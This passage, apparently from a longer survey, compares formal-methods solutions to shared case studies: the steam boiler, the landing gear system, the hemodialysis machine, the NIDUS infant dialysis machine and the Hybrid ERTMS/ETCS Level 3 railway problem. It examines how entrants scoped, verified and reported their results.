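| PVS, Vitt and Hooman | Specification and program in one framework | A related paper covers only the real-time part | Program derived in machine-checked steps |
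| SPIN, Duval and Cattel | Several models, the last with device failures | Various details in the simpler models | Safety and liveness checked; program linked to a simulation |
| HyTech, Henzinger and Wong-Toi | Two linear approximations of the boiler, with controllers | Most of the error protocols | Controllers verified; control parameters calculated |

The proofs are not equally reliable either. Butler and colleagues did not check theirs by machine. Gunter Leeb and Nancy Lynch modelled the boiler and its controller as *timed automata*, state machines with clocks, and also proved safety properties by hand. Archer and Heitmeyer (1997), in *Verifying Hybrid Systems Modeled as Timed Automata*, later checked that solution with PVS and found several errors. Most were minor, but at least two were errors in reasoning that took some work to correct. The book's readers could not easily tell whether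 the other hand proofs contained similar mistakes.

### Did the entrants choose their own ground?

The differences in the table suggest that the boiler problem was a poor basis for comparing methods. It combines several tasks: controlling a continuous quantity, switching between modes, diagnosing faults and exchanging messages. Entrants could simplify any of these and interpret the unclear passages themselves, so they could pick the task that suited their method, which is the usual risk with an exemplar. Successes at different tasks can't be ranked. If the organisers had required HyTech users to verify the whole failure protocol, or the algebraic specifiers to calculate safe pump settings, the book might have contained some instructive failures.

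Later and less prominent solutions fit this account. In *Streams of Steam*, Broy, Regensburger and colleagues (1998) say that their specification is not complete. They ignore the number of pumps and begin with only four controller states, because they aim to show how their method, FOCUS, can accommodate control theory and the tables that engineers like to use. In *TRIO Specification of a Steam Boiler Controller*, Gargantini and Morzenti leave the equipment's features open and prescribe no control strategy, so that others can reuse the specification. This is sensible for a specification, but it means there is no result to compare with the pump settings from HyTech.

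It is less clear that entrants chose the parts that suited their methods. Entrants had limited space, and Leßke and Merz moved their complete specification and proofs to the CD-ROM that came with the book. The two also had no tool for running TLA+ specifications, because none existed at the time. Their solution covers the controller, the boiler, failure detection and messages, which are hardly just the convenient parts of the problem.

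Defenders of the boiler problem can reply that the choice of which part to solve is informative. An engineer with a particular job needs to know what each method is for, and an overall ranking would not help much with that. The HyTech solution shows that a tool can calculate control parameters, and the algebraic one shows how to find and document the gaps in a customer's text. The TLA+ solution lacks a program, which reflects a real limitation of TLA+ in 1995. If the organisers had made everyone do the same narrow task, these differences would not have been visible.

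This reply holds only if the choices came from the methods and not from the people who used them. B and action systems are a counterexample. Their mathematics is similar and both groups relied on refinement, yet only the action systems group modelled the boiler. An engineer who concluded from the two solutions that B is unsuitable for modelling physical surroundings would be mistaking Abrial's priorities for a limit of the method. The two TLA treatments are better evidence for the reply, since different people in 1993 and 1995 both modelled the plant and ended up with safety proofs that depend on accurate failure reports, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern. Duval and Cattel came closest to separating the method from its users, because the same two people worked from the same specification in both SPIN and Lustre.

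The reply also holds only if readers can see what each solution left out, and the entrants' own statements do not always show this. In answer to the organisers' evaluation questions, Butler and colleagues wrote that they had specified the whole system, and Leßke and Merz that they had specified all its parts. Both statements are defensible, but only Leßke and Merz specified how the controller should detect a failed sensor.

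The organisers could have compared the entries on one point while leaving entrants most of their freedom. For example, they could have asked every entrant whether the controller detects a level sensor stuck at its last value, after how many cycles, and under what assumptions about the steam. Entrants without a model of the boiler would have had to add one or admit that they could not answer.

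## The landing gear problem of 2014 and what made it hard

Nearly twenty years after the steam boiler, the organisers of the ABZ conference in Toulouse wanted to show how much formal methods had improved. In *ABZ 2014*, the conference's case-study proceedings, Boniol, Wiels and colleagues (2014) present an aircraft's landing gear as a complex problem that is representative of industrial needs. But complexity affects methods differently. An enormous number of states can make a problem infeasible for a model checker while adding little difficulty for a theorem prover. A 15-second time limit is routine for a tool with clocks, but some notations can't express it. Before we credit a method with solving a hard problem, we need to know what made the problem hard for that method.

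The proceedings contain eleven solutions, six of which later appeared in extended form. Work on the problem continued until at least 2021, when *An Automatically Verified Prototype of a Landing Gear System* and *Modeling and Analysis of the Landing Gear System with the Generalized Contracts* came out.

### How the landing gear works

Boniol and Wiels, in *Landing gear system*, propose the problem "as a benchmark", although in Sim's terms it is an exemplar. The aircraft has three landing sets, at the front, left and right, each with a gear and a door. A hydraulic cylinder moves each gear and each door. Five electrically operated valves control the oil supply to the cylinders. The general valve lets oil in from the aircraft's hydraulic circuit, and the other four each control one movement: opening the doors, closing the doors, extending the gears or retracting the gears. Each valve serves all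 three sets, so the software can't move one door alone. Latches hold the doors closed, but only oil pressure holds them open.

The pilot has a handle with two positions, Up and Down, and three lights. Green means that the gears are locked down, orange that something is moving, and red that the system has failed. When the pilot moves the handle to Down, the software goes through eight steps:

1. Power the general valve.
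2. Power the door-opening valve.
3. Once all three doors are open, power the gear-extension valve.
4. Once all three gears are locked down, cut the power to the gear-extension valve.
5. Cut the power to the door-opening valve.
6. Power the door-closing valve.
7. Once all three doors are locked shut, cut the power to the door-closing valve.
8. Cut the power to the general valve.

Retraction works the same way, except that the gears stay down if there is weight on the wheels. The pilot can reverse the handle at any moment, as often as they like, and the software must continue from the matching point of the opposite sequence. For example, if the pilot chooses Up while the doors are closing after an extension, the doors open again.

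Much of the equipment is there in case something breaks. Eighteen sensors monitor the gears, the doors, the weight on the wheels, the oil pressure, the handle and a safety switch. Each consists of three independent sensors, so the software receives 54 signals. If one of the three signals differs from the other two, the software ignores it from then on. If the remaining two later disagree, the software turns on the red light.

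Two identical computers, called computing modules, run the same software on the same signals. An electrical OR joins their outputs, so a valve receives power if either module orders it. If one module stops sending orders, the other can still lower the gears. But a faulty module can also power a valve when it shouldn't. The safety switch limits the damage by cutting off the general valve about 20 seconds after the pilot last moved the handle.

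### States, failures and time

The organisers named three main difficulties: the number of states, the handling of failures, and time.

A tripled sensor can send 2³ = 8 combinations of signals, so 18 of them can send 8¹⁸, or about 18 quadrillion. With the valves, cylinders, switch and handle, the organisers counted more than 2⁷⁰ states, and with failures more than 2¹⁰⁰. These figures include every combination, even those in which the sensors report a door as both open and closed. A model checker may need far fewer. In *Model-Checking Real-Time Properties of an Aircraft Landing Gear System Using Fiacre*, Berthomieu, Dal Zilio and Fronc needed only about 90,000 states, not counting differences in timing, for a model with all three landing sets and no failures. Working copies of a sensor always agree in their model, so they stored each tripled sensor as one value and a count of the working copies.

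Failures make the problem difficult because the parts can break in different ways and with different probabilities, and the requirements cover both normal and faulty operation. Twelve of the 19 requirements involve time. When everything works, the gears must be in position and the doors closed within 15 seconds of the pilot's order. If a door or gear does not respond to its valve within 7 or 10 seconds, depending on the movement, the software must report a failure.

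We can check part of the 15-second requirement by hand. The safety switch takes 0.8 seconds to close, and the general valve takes another second to build up pressure, by which time the door valve is ready too. The slower doors need 1.9 seconds to unlock and open. The gear-extension valve adds a second, and the slower gears need 2.8 seconds to unlock, come down and lock. Movements can take up to 20% longer than these averages, so the gears are locked after at most

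0.8 + 1 + 1.2 × 1.9 + 1 + 1.2 × 2.8 = 8.44 seconds.

Berthomieu and colleagues found by model checking that 8.5 seconds is always enough, but 8.4 is not. This result is much stronger than the sum because it covers every pattern of handle movements at least a tenth of a second apart, while the sum covers only one uninterrupted extension. Closing the doors adds about 3.4 seconds, or 5.9 if they must wait for the pressure holding them open to go. The problem text doesn't specify which applies, but the total stays below 15 seconds either way.

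Boniol and Wiels also offered a weaker version of this requirement, in which the gears only have to reach their position eventually. An aircraft that took an hour to lower its wheels would satisfy it. Entrants whose tools could not handle time could therefore verify this version instead.

### Which failures count

In their later account of the problem, the organisers gave every component a failure rate. A single sensor, mechanical part or hydraulic part fails about once in 1,000 flight hours, and a computing module about once in 10,000. Failures are independent, so their probabilities multiply. A solution only has to handle combinations of failures with a probability above 10⁻⁷.

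There are 54 single sensors, five valves, six cylinders and one switch, which makes 66 parts with the higher rate. Leaving aside oil leaks, this gives the following combinations:

| What fails | Probability in one hour | Does it count? | Number of combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 66 parts | 10⁻³ | Yes | 66 |
| One module | 10⁻⁴ | Yes | 2 |
| Two of the 66 parts | 10⁻⁶ | Yes | 2,145 |
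| One module and one part | 10⁻⁷ | On the boundary | 132 |
| Both modules | 10⁻⁸ | No | 1 |
| Three of the 66 parts | 10⁻⁹ | No | 45,760 |

The double failures include failures of two sensors from the same triple, which can defeat the voting. Suppose that two of the three sensors for "right gear locked down" get stuck at "true" while the gear is down. All three sensors agree until the gear retracts and the working one changes to "false". The other two then outvote it, and the software ignores it permanently. Because the software still registers the gear as down when the time limit runs out, it reports a blocked gear, although the gear has moved normally. A solution without tripled sensors can't represent this case.

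A limit of 10⁻⁵ would have removed all the double failures, and a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ would have added more than 45,000 triple failures. At 10⁻⁷, a failed module together with a failed sensor is exactly on the boundary and is excluded only by the words "greater than", which is a fragile way to decide whether software must cope with 132 combinations. The result also depends on the length of the flight. The organisers' figures are for one hour, but over two hours the probability of losing a module and a sensor is about 4 × 10⁻⁷, well above the limit. After four hours the loss of both modules would count too, and after five hours so would triple failures.

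The limit also applies to each combination separately. Together, the excluded triple failures have a probability of about 5 in 100,000 per hour, more than 400 times the limit. Excluding them may be acceptable in an exercise, but they aren't necessarily negligible in an aircraft.

Boniol and Wiels's text for the 2014 conference left out both the failure rates and the limit. Entrants had to decide for themselves which failures to include, and their choices differed widely.

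### What was hard for model checkers

Berthomieu and colleagues' model shows how much the difficulty depends on modelling choices. Their first version recorded the position of every cylinder in steps of 100 milliseconds. With a single landing set and only four handle movements, it had 112 million states and took five and a half hours to analyse. The later version recorded only how long each movement takes. With one landing set and unlimited handle movements, it had 16,000 states and took 41 seconds to analyse. Redundancy also lengthened the analysis. With all three sets, one analysis took two hours with both computing modules and seven minutes with one.

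When nothing failed, checking the system with a pilot who could move the handle any number of times took less than half as long as with a pilot limited to 14 movements. The limit required a counter, which added states. But with failures, Berthomieu and colleagues could not check the unlimited case in a reasonable time, and reported results for at most six movements. They considered only stuck cylinders, and one type of failure at a time.

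Berthomieu and colleagues found a counterexample to their first version of a failure requirement. If a door is stuck and the pilot keeps moving the handle, each time within seven seconds of the last, the timer never runs out and the pilot never sees the red light. They ruled this out by assuming that the pilot eventually leaves the handle alone. The requirement held under that assumption, but a pilot whose wheels won't come down might well keep trying the handle.

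Teodorov, Dhaussy and Le Roux (2015), in *Environment-driven reachability for timed systems*, dealt with more failures by dividing up the environment. They listed 18 ways a valve, cylinder or switch could fail and built a separate scenario for each possible set of one, two or three failures, 885 in all. The pilot moved the handle three times in each scenario. A scenario never returns to an earlier step, so the tool can save memory by deleting the states from finished steps. The tool could analyse all 18 single failures, although two needed either a computer with 128 gigabytes of memory or a further division into smaller problems. The team analysed 163 scenarios and more than 2.2 billion states, but some double failures were too large even for the bigger computer.

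The organisers' later limit excludes triple failures, which made up 81 of the 163 scenarios. Those 81 were 27 sets of failures, each in three different orders, whereas the total of 885 ignores order. Teodorov and colleagues left more than half of the double failures unexamined, although all of these fall within the limit. They also assumed perfect sensors and a single perfect computing module, which excludes most of the failures in the table. They checked only two properties because their main interest was in how large a system the tool could explore.

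### What was hard for other methods

For Event-B users, who rely mainly on proof, the number of proofs matters more than the number of states. Wen Su and Abrial, in the proceedings that Boniol and colleagues edited, modelled the landing gear three times. The first model required about 2,000 proofs, the second 1,000 and the third 500. They used the same notation each time, so the fourfold drop in proofs came from better structure alone.

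All three models leave out the tripled sensors and the second module. Su and Abrial wrote that they did not see how the software could distinguish a broken wire from one that sends "false". They expected the time limits to reveal such faults anyway. But the voting rule doesn't need this distinction, because it only compares the three signals.

Mammar and Laleau (2017), in *Modeling a landing gear system in Event-B*, used refinement to take on the difficulties one at a time, starting with a model without time or failures and adding both in steps. Before each round of proofs, they ran the model and used a model checker to find simple mistakes, which saved them from trying to prove false statements. Méry and Singh (2014), in *Modeling an Aircraft Landing System in Event-B*, also used the ProB model checker to look for deadlocks and to animate their model. Another team used ProB to produce pictures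 of the moving gears and doors, which prove nothing but help an engineer notice when a model does not behave like a landing gear.

André, Attiogbé and Lanoix (2018) also used Event-B in *Modelling and Analysing the Landing Gear System*, and redundancy was the hard part. Unlike Su and Abrial, they included both the tripled sensors and the two modules. Of the 619 proofs they needed, Rodin found 547 automatically and they completed 6 by hand. The other 66 remained open, and 64 came from the refinements that split the controller into two modules. Rodin became very slow on the larger models, and ProB could no longer run them. They did not deal with time limits or any of the requirements about failures.

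Time was the obstacle for Abstract State Machines because Arcaini, Gargantini and Riccobene, in *Modeling and Analyzing using ASMs*, had no analysis tool that supported it. They proved the weaker version of the 15-second requirement and replaced all the 7- and 10-second limits with a single "timeout" signal, which the environment turns on. Their model has a rule that reports an anomaly if, for example, the door-opening valve has power, a door is not open and the timeout is on. The matching requirement has almost the same wording as the rule, so the check mostly confirms that they copied the requirement into the model correctly. It can't show that seven seconds is a suitable limit or that the timer works.

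A later version of this solution came closer to a finished product than the others. The team used automatic provers to check the refinement steps and ended with a Java program, which they tested against the model and monitored while it ran. *AutoReq* (2017), which presents a method for writing and verifying requirements, also drew on this solution.

Richard Banach used Hybrid Event-B, an extension of Event-B that can describe continuous movement. It can therefore describe a system of oil, cylinders and software more directly than any of the purely discrete notations. But Hybrid Event-B had no verification tool at the time, so Banach could not use it to produce a machine-checked proof.

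### A requirement that conflicts with the procedure

Another difficulty, which the organisers did not list, is an ambiguous word in one of the requirements. The requirement allows "stimulation" of the door valves only when all three gears are locked up or down. In the eight-step sequence, however, the door-opening valve has power from step 2 to step 5, because nothing else holds the doors open, and the gears move during that time. The requirement and the sequence are consistent if "stimulation" means switching the valve on, but if it means the whole time the valve has power, software that follows the sequence violates the requirement every time the pilot lowers the gears.

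Arcaini and colleagues chose the second meaning and could still prove the requirement because their model cuts the power to the door-opening valve as soon as the doors are open, before the gears move. The doors in the model stay open because it does not include oil pressure, but nothing would hold them open in the aircraft that Boniol and Wiels describe.

André and colleagues list the same requirement as covered, but their formula for it states that the gear-retraction valve has power only when the doors are open, which is half of a different requirement. Both papers report success, and a reader would notice the mistakes only by comparing the formulas with the original text. Neither mistake has much to do with the number of states.

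### Were the methods powerful enough?

The organisers concluded that formal methods and their tools were now powerful enough to model and verify systems as complex as the landing gear, but that many difficulties remained. In the preface to the proceedings, Boniol and colleagues acknowledged that the papers did not necessarily model every aspect of the system.

For normal operation, the evidence supports the organisers. Berthomieu and colleagues verified the requirements with three landing sets, continuous time and a pilot who could reverse the handle any number of times. Verification had also progressed since an earlier study of a military landing gear. *Experiences in using model checking to verify real time properties* had found that the success of four tools depended heavily on how they handled time. Berthomieu and colleagues report that one of those tools took nearly six hours in 2006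 to check a version with a single landing set, while theirs took 41 seconds. They warn that the two specifications may differ and that computers had become much faster. They consider memory use a fairer comparison, and it fell from 761 to 24 megabytes.

The evidence is much weaker for failures, which are the subject of ten of the 19 requirements. None of the tools in the 2006 study could handle these ten. In 2014, Berthomieu and colleagues checked four of them, but only for stuck cylinders and a pilot limited to a few moves. Arcaini and colleagues checked eight, without real durations or the second module. Teodorov and colleagues explored many more failures but did not check the full list of requirements. André and colleagues modelled wrong sensor values but did not prove how the software responds to them.

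All four teams left out the last two requirements, which apply whenever at least one computing module works. They require the red light to be on if the pilot has held the handle in one position for 15 seconds and the gears are not locked where they should be. Berthomieu and colleagues thought they could add these requirements easily, and for stuck cylinders they may have been right. But the requirements matter most when the other checks miss the fault, such as when a module sends false orders or two stuck sensors outvote a working one. To verify those cases, a team would have needed the tripled sensors, both modules and real time in the same model. Each of these was possible with at least one method in 2014, but none of the four teams verified the failure requirements with all three together.

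## The hemodialysis machine of 2016 and how realistic a shared problem can be

After the landing gear, the ABZ organisers chose a medical problem, the hemodialysis machine of 2016. They wanted realistic problems, and a problem can be realistic in several ways. It can have a realistic *document*, with the length, jargon and contradictions of an industrial specification. It can have a realistic *process*, in which developers must satisfy safety standards, clinicians and regulators. It can also concern a real *product*, whose makers can answer questions and change the design when somebody finds a fault. The hemodialysis problem had a realistic document but little of the other two. A project on a dialysis machine for babies and the ABZ railway problem of 2018 show what those add.

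### A machine that cleans blood

Mashkoor's *The Hemodialysis Machine Case Study* describes a machine for patients whose kidneys have failed. A pump moves the patient's blood through the dialyzer, a canister of thin fibres with semipermeable walls. Dialysing fluid flows on the other side of the walls and carries away the waste. The machine also removes excess water, adds heparin to prevent clots and checks for air bubbles before the blood returns to the patient. If the dialysing fluid has the wrong temperature or composition, a bypass sends it straight to the drain.

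Treatment has three phases. During *preparation*, the machine tests itself and the staff rinse the tubes and set the parameters. *Initiation*, despite its name, covers both the patient's connection to the machine and the whole treatment. In the *ending* phase, the machine returns the blood in the tubes to the patient and the staff empty the dialyzer.

Mashkoor lists 11 general safety requirements, S-1 to S-11, and 36 software requirements, R-1 to R-36. Most of the software requirements describe a dangerous condition in which the software must stop something and raise an alarm. Under R-9, for example, the software must stop the blood pump if the pressure in the return line "exceeds +450mmHg for more than 3 seconds" while the staff connect the patient. R-16 sets a limit of 310 seconds for connecting the patient, after which "the software shall change to the initiation phase".

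If p(s) is the pressure at time s, in seconds, R-9 becomes:

if p(s) > 450 for every s from t − 3 to t, then at time t the pump is off and the alarm is on.

Event-B has no built-in clock, so Hoang, Snook and colleagues (2017), in *Validating and Verifying the Requirements and Design of a Haemodialysis Machine*, gave the controller a 3-second timer. It starts when the pressure rises above the limit and switches off if the pressure returns to normal. When it reaches zero, the controller must treat the pressure as abnormal before time in the model can advance. The model therefore assumes that the software is never late, as the water tank's controller did.

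The formula also exposes a gap in the requirement. Suppose the pressure stays at 460 for 2.9 seconds, dips below 450 for a moment and rises again. R-9 alone would never trigger the alarm, however often this happened. R-5 has no delay and might catch the problem, depending on where the machine has set another pressure limit. A formal-methods researcher can find this gap, but only someone who knows dialysis can say whether it could hurt a patient.

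### Contradictions that nobody could settle

S-1 requires the staff to connect the arterial and venous ends of the blood circuit to the patient at the same time. But in Mashkoor's description of the treatment, they connect the arterial end first, wait until blood has filled the tubes, and only then connect the venous end. S-5 forbids connecting the patient outside the initiation phase, but the patient is still connected when the ending phase begins.

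Hoang and colleagues at Southampton discovered both conflicts when their proofs failed. They weakened S-1 to require both connections only during therapy, and S-5 to also allow a connection during the return of the blood. Arcaini, Bonfanti and colleagues used Abstract State Machines in *Integrating Formal Methods into Medical Software Development* (2017) and also found S-1 false. But they noticed that "be connected" in S-5 could mean either being attached or the act of attaching someone. They proved that S-5 is true as written if it means the act.

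One team reported S-5 as faulty and had to revise it, while the other reported it as ambiguous but could prove it. They differed because they read two words differently, not because of their methods. The teams also disagreed about S-6, which restricts the use of the blood pump for infusion. Hoang and colleagues list it as proved, while Arcaini and colleagues could not find a satisfactory way to formalise it. Neither team could make sense of R-16, because the machine is already in the initiation phase while the staff connect the patient.

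Arcaini and colleagues wrote that S-5 needed clarification from the stakeholders. Mashkoor, who had written the problem, was a co-author. If even he couldn't settle its meaning, entrants had little hope of doing so. The document had the contradictions of an industrial specification, but entrants had no customer to ask about them.

### What the solutions covered

Hoang and colleagues stated a hypothesis in advance, which is unusual for a shared problem. They proposed that the Event-B tools can deal with every type of requirement in a "typical medical device". They used two criteria: whether the tools could handle each kind of requirement, and whether they did so appropriately. For example, a safety property needs a proof, but animation is enough for a user interface. They acknowledged that the second criterion was partly subjective.

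The Southampton team dealt with 19 of the 36 software requirements and 10 of the 11 general ones. They left out water removal, air detection, temperature and power failure, which they expected to be easy to add. They proved only four requirements, including the two they had weakened, and checked the rest by running the model. This is consistent with the hypothesis, which is about kinds of requirement rather than their number. But it also means the result depends on how typical the document is of medical devices, and the team had no second device to compare it with.

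The document's biggest omission was a model of the patient. Three general requirements concern the relationship between blood flow and arterial pressure, but Mashkoor gives no equations for it, and Hoang and colleagues could not find any elsewhere. They invented a plausible relationship, based on how pumps usually behave, and ran their controller against it. The flow was unstable at first. The instability had not appeared in an earlier simulation because its controller reacted continuously, whereas the Event-B controller acted every tenth of a second. The finding was useful, but they had set the initial flow at 30 millilitres a minute, and Mashkoor describes a machine that moves about a pint a minute. The simulation tested the controller with an invented patient and could not show that the settings would suit a real one.

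Arcaini and colleagues concentrated on the development process, comparing their method step by step with IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical software, and with ten principles of the US Food and Drug Administration. Refinement covered the steps from requirements to detailed design, and model checking supplied evidence at each stage. The testing steps required a program, but they had no access to a real machine's software, so two of them wrote a prototype in Java. They generated 183 tests from the model, and some failed because the programmers had misunderstood the requirements, which is the kind of mistake a real project would want to catch.

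They report proving 39 of the 47 requirements, although the 39 apparently include S-1, which they also report as false. To make model checking possible, they replaced numbers with a few named values, so a temperature above 41 °C became "HIGH". They also used a single property to cover ten requirements about air in the blood. Those ten include three limits on the amount of air, depending on the flow. Mashkoor's flow ranges overlap at exactly 200 millilitres a minute, where two limits apply, 0.2 and 0.3 millilitres. The model cannot reveal this conflict because it records only whether the amount of air is permitted.

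The comparison with the standards also showed that Arcaini and colleagues had no way to integrate risk management, which the regulators expect, and that their method lacked mature support for estimating probabilities. The document would not have helped much with risk management, since few of its software requirements state the hazard they address.

Other entrants modelled parts of the machine that these two solutions treated less directly. Banach used Hybrid Event-B, as with the landing gear, and had to prove everything by hand. A solution in Circus, which combines Z with a notation for communicating processes, covered some aspects of the machine but had to be translated by hand before a model checker could read it.

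### When the equipment fails

Leupolz, Habermaier and Reif (2018), in *Quantitative and qualitative safety analysis of a hemodialysis machine with S#*, asked a different question: what happens when correct software controls equipment that can break? They added the pumps, the dialyzer, the fluid flows and the patient to the model, along with nine possible faults. Their tool, S#, then looked for *minimal cut sets*, combinations of faults that can cause a hazard and from which no fault can be removed. Any one of six faults could make the treatment fail, but contaminated blood could reach the patient only after two faults:

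| Faults | Probability in a six-hour treatment |
|---|---|
| Water heater fails and bypass fails | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Dialyzer membrane ruptures and return valve does not close | 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Dialyzer membrane ruptures and safety detector misses the blood | 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Each probability is the product of two failure probabilities. Mashkoor's text gives no failure rates, so Leupolz and colleagues chose some for illustration. Almost all of the danger seems to come from the heater and the bypass because of the rates they chose. They assumed that the heater fails once in 100 hours. If they had assumed it was as reliable as the blood pump, the first probability would be a thousand times smaller. The pairs of faults are more useful than the probabilities because they do not depend on the rates.

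The model advances in one-hour steps, so it can't represent R-9's three-second limit. It also leaves out the preparation phase. Leupolz and colleagues say that a fuller analysis would require interviews with domain experts.

### A real machine for babies

The Newcastle Infant Dialysis and Ultrafiltration System, or NIDUS, treats babies who weigh less than 8 kilograms. Some of them have less than 100 millilitres of blood, so a machine for adults is too large and too imprecise. Doctors had used NIDUS experimentally for years before anyone formally analysed its software. *Haemodialysing babies weighing <8 kg* (Coulthard, Crosier and colleagues, 2014) reports 354 sessions with ten babies and no clinically important incidents.

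The machine's developers, a small team with no experience of formal methods, needed regulatory approval to make it more widely available. *Formal Techniques in the Safety Analysis of Software Components* (Harrison, Freitas and colleagues, 2019) describes how a formal analyst joined the team when the machine was almost finished. By then it was too late to develop the software by refinement, as most ABZ entrants do. Harrison and colleagues doubted that a team with such limited resources could have done so anyway.

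The analyst started from the team's existing spreadsheet, which controlled the machine and had 93 states and 30 events, and from its *risk log*, a list of hazards and the measures against them. The analyst took about seven hours to turn the spreadsheet into a first model by hand, and later wrote a program to do it. The team then discussed the requirements in meetings, where the analyst could usually change the model and show the result on the spot.

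One requirement says that when one of the machine's two main syringes moves forward, the other must move backward. The model checker found a sequence of events that violated it, which the team examined and judged acceptably safe. Other violations followed, but none occurred during dialysis, so the team limited the requirement to dialysis, and the analyst then proved it. Another requirement, that every error must lead to an error state, held only after the team had corrected the list of error states and allowed exceptions for an inhibited alarm, the reset mode and a warm start.

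Weakening a requirement until it passes looks suspicious. Hoang and colleagues had also weakened requirements, but they could do no more than make S-1 and S-5 consistent with the rest of Mashkoor's text. In Newcastle, the people who had built the machine considered whether each exception could harm a baby and recorded their reasons for the regulator. Such judgements can be wrong, especially when developers assess their own product, but an assessor can read the reasons and disagree.

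The project also had to deal with existing code, about 4,500 lines in a mixture of C and C++. Few verification tools accept such a mixture, and Harrison and colleagues needed the makers of their chosen tool to extend it for the project. The analysis revealed eight potential bugs, two of which could have had serious consequences if someone had later compiled the program for different hardware. After further tests and simulations, the team judged the current machine safe and recorded the problem for future versions.

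Formal analysis was only a small part of the safety case. The risk log contained 252 requirements, and model checking at least partly supported 47 of the measures in it. Hardware protected the baby against bubbles and clots even if the software failed. Someone who had seen only a shared problem about the software might have assumed that proofs about the controller were the main evidence of safety.

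The developers included the analysis in their submission to the regulator. *I-KID study protocol* (Lambert, Sharma and Matthews, 2021) describes the plan for a randomised study of NIDUS with 95 babies in six British centres, and *The Infant KIdney Dialysis and Utrafiltration (I-KID) Study* (Lambert, Hiu and colleagues, 2023) reports how the machine compared with existing treatments. The study tested the machine, not the formal analysis. Nobody developed a second NIDUS without the analysis, or gave the same spreadsheet and risk log to a team with a different method.

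### A railway standard that was still changing

For the 2018 conference, the organisers chose Hybrid ERTMS/ETCS Level 3, a specification that the railway industry was still working on. ERTMS is the European system for managing trains, and ETCS is its train control component. Traditional trackside equipment can detect that a section is occupied, but not where in the section the train is. Under Hybrid Level 3, the railway divides each section into virtual subsections and uses position reports from the trains to locate them. A second train can then enter an occupied section and follow the first at a safe distance, without extra detectors on the track.

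*The Hybrid ERTMS/ETCS Level 3 Case Study* (Hoang, Butler and Reichl, 2018) summarises the rules and refers entrants to version 1A of the full specification. A subsection can be free, occupied, ambiguous or unknown. "Unknown" means nobody has proved it is empty, perhaps because a train has stopped sending reports or lost some of its wagons. The problem is simpler than a real railway because all trains travel in the same direction along a straight line.

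A team from the University of Düsseldorf and Thales, a railway supplier, worked on the same specification for a demonstration with real trains. *Using a Formal B Model at Runtime in a Demonstration* (Hansen, Leuschel and colleagues, 2018) reports that Thales asked the university for help in June 2017, with the demonstration due that December. The team had no time to refine the model into program code, so it used the ProB tool to execute the B model directly.

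Hansen and colleagues reported more than 30 issues to the specification's authors. One was the word "or" in a rule for detecting *ghost trains*, objects that occupy the track but are unknown to the control system. When a section becomes occupied, the rule treats the cause as a ghost if no train has permission to enter or no known train is there. But the detector on the track usually reacts before the next position report arrives, so a train with permission would usually count as a ghost when it entered an empty section. They concluded that the "or" should be an "and".

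They constructed a sequence of events that exposed a more dangerous issue, in which a subsection counted as free although a train that had lost contact was standing on it. The system could then have let another train enter. The cause was a faulty rule for when to stop treating nearby subsections as unknown.

Other entrants also found defects. Arcaini, Ježek and Kofroň (2018) reported problems and ambiguities from a solution that used the model checker Spin. Researchers at Southampton could not prove the system safe if trains rolled backwards or if the railway withdrew a train's permission to proceed. Snook reports in *Behavior Driven Formal Modelling* that this led to a revision of the specification. Two updated versions also included changes prompted by the Düsseldorf team's reports.

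In the demonstration, the B model controlled real trains on a British test track, together with Thales's existing equipment. An image from ProB shows the model running in real time as one train follows another into an occupied section, on a different virtual subsection. The demonstration showed that the concept was feasible and that an interpreter could run a formal model fast enough for real-time use. A few runs on a test track can't show that the system is safe in every situation, and the dangerous case with the lost train was found using the model, not on the track.

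### What realism bought and what it cost

A clear benefit of the railway problem's realism was that somebody corrected the mistakes entrants found. Mashkoor wanted the dialysis problem to stimulate research and teaching, and correcting S-5 would not have changed any machine. Unlike either group of entrants, the NIDUS team could decide that a violation was harmless and explain why.

The drawback was that results became harder to compare. All the railway entrants could start from version 1A, but the Düsseldorf team had Thales engineers as co-authors, a fixed deadline and a test track. ProB was also their own tool, and they had already built it into other software. These advantages may have helped them find the 30 issues as much as B did. To compare B with Spin, or with the Event-B model that Mammar, Frappier and colleagues presented in *An Event-B Model of the Hybrid ERTMS/ETCS Level 3 Standard*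 (2018), the organisers would have needed a common list of defects and a record of which team found each one. In *Models for formal methods and tools* (2025), ter Beek counts the railway problem among the successes of formal methods, but credits "a variety of formal methods and tools" rather than any single one.

The ambiguities in a realistic document make results harder to compare, as the one in S-5 did, and without a customer or a product the entrants can't find out which interpretation is right. Removing all the ambiguities would make comparison easier, but it would also remove one of the main things that formal methods are good at finding. The organisers could keep the ambiguous text, ask entrants to record the problems they find, and publish one set of answers for everyone before the proofs begin. For S-5, they would only have had to say whether "connected" meant attached or being attached.

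## Who judged the solutions, and by what measure

If the organisers of a shared problem publish one reading of every ambiguous requirement, all the entrants work on the same problem, but someone still has to decide which solutions succeeded. In most of the rounds described so far, the entrants judged their own solutions by reporting what they had modelled and proved. Other organisers appointed judges or wrote a program to calculate scores, which made the results easier to compare but also changed the kind of work the entrants had to do.

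### The questions of 1995

The organisers of the steam boiler seminar put the same questions to every entrant. Leßke and Merz end their TLA+ solution with five numbered answers, which show roughly what the questions were:

1. Which parts of the system does the solution specify?
2. Does it include a running program, and has anyone linked the program to the boiler simulator?
3. How does it compare with the other solutions?
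4. How long did the work take, and how long does a programmer need to learn the method?
5. How much training does a reader need to understand the solution?

An engineer choosing a method would want to know all of this, but an outsider could easily check only the answer to the second question, which was no for Leßke and Merz.

On the fourth, Leßke and Merz reported spending about four weeks on the initial solution and another two on the published version. The paper has two authors, so six weeks could mean 30 person-days of work or 60. They also thought programmers could start writing TLA specifications after a few days, and understand the boiler solution after a few days of training. They based this on their own experience and reported no test with programmers. They said the difficult part is finding a suitable abstraction and dividing up the problem, which surely takes longer than a few days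 to learn.

The third question required competitors to assess one another's solutions. Leßke and Merz acknowledged that a solution in TLT, a similar formalism, treats failure detection in much more detail than theirs. Still, people who have just spent six weeks on their own solution are unlikely to have studied twenty others as carefully.

### The Light Control study of 2000

Five years later, a journal published six solutions to a problem about controlling the lights on one floor of a building. *The Light Control Case Study* (Börger and Gotzhein, 2000) classified them by ten criteria: coverage, effort in eight-hour person-days, means of presentation, description style, modularity, traceability to the original text, reusability, tool support, validation, and verification. The "needs" in the table are the units of the problem text.

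| Method | Coverage | Person-days | Tools | Validation and verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract State Machines | All needs, whole floor | 14 | AsmGofer, which runs the model | Simulation; consistency |
| PVS, a theorem prover | All user needs, the rooms | 20 | PVS | Review and trial proofs; type checks, interactive consistency proofs |
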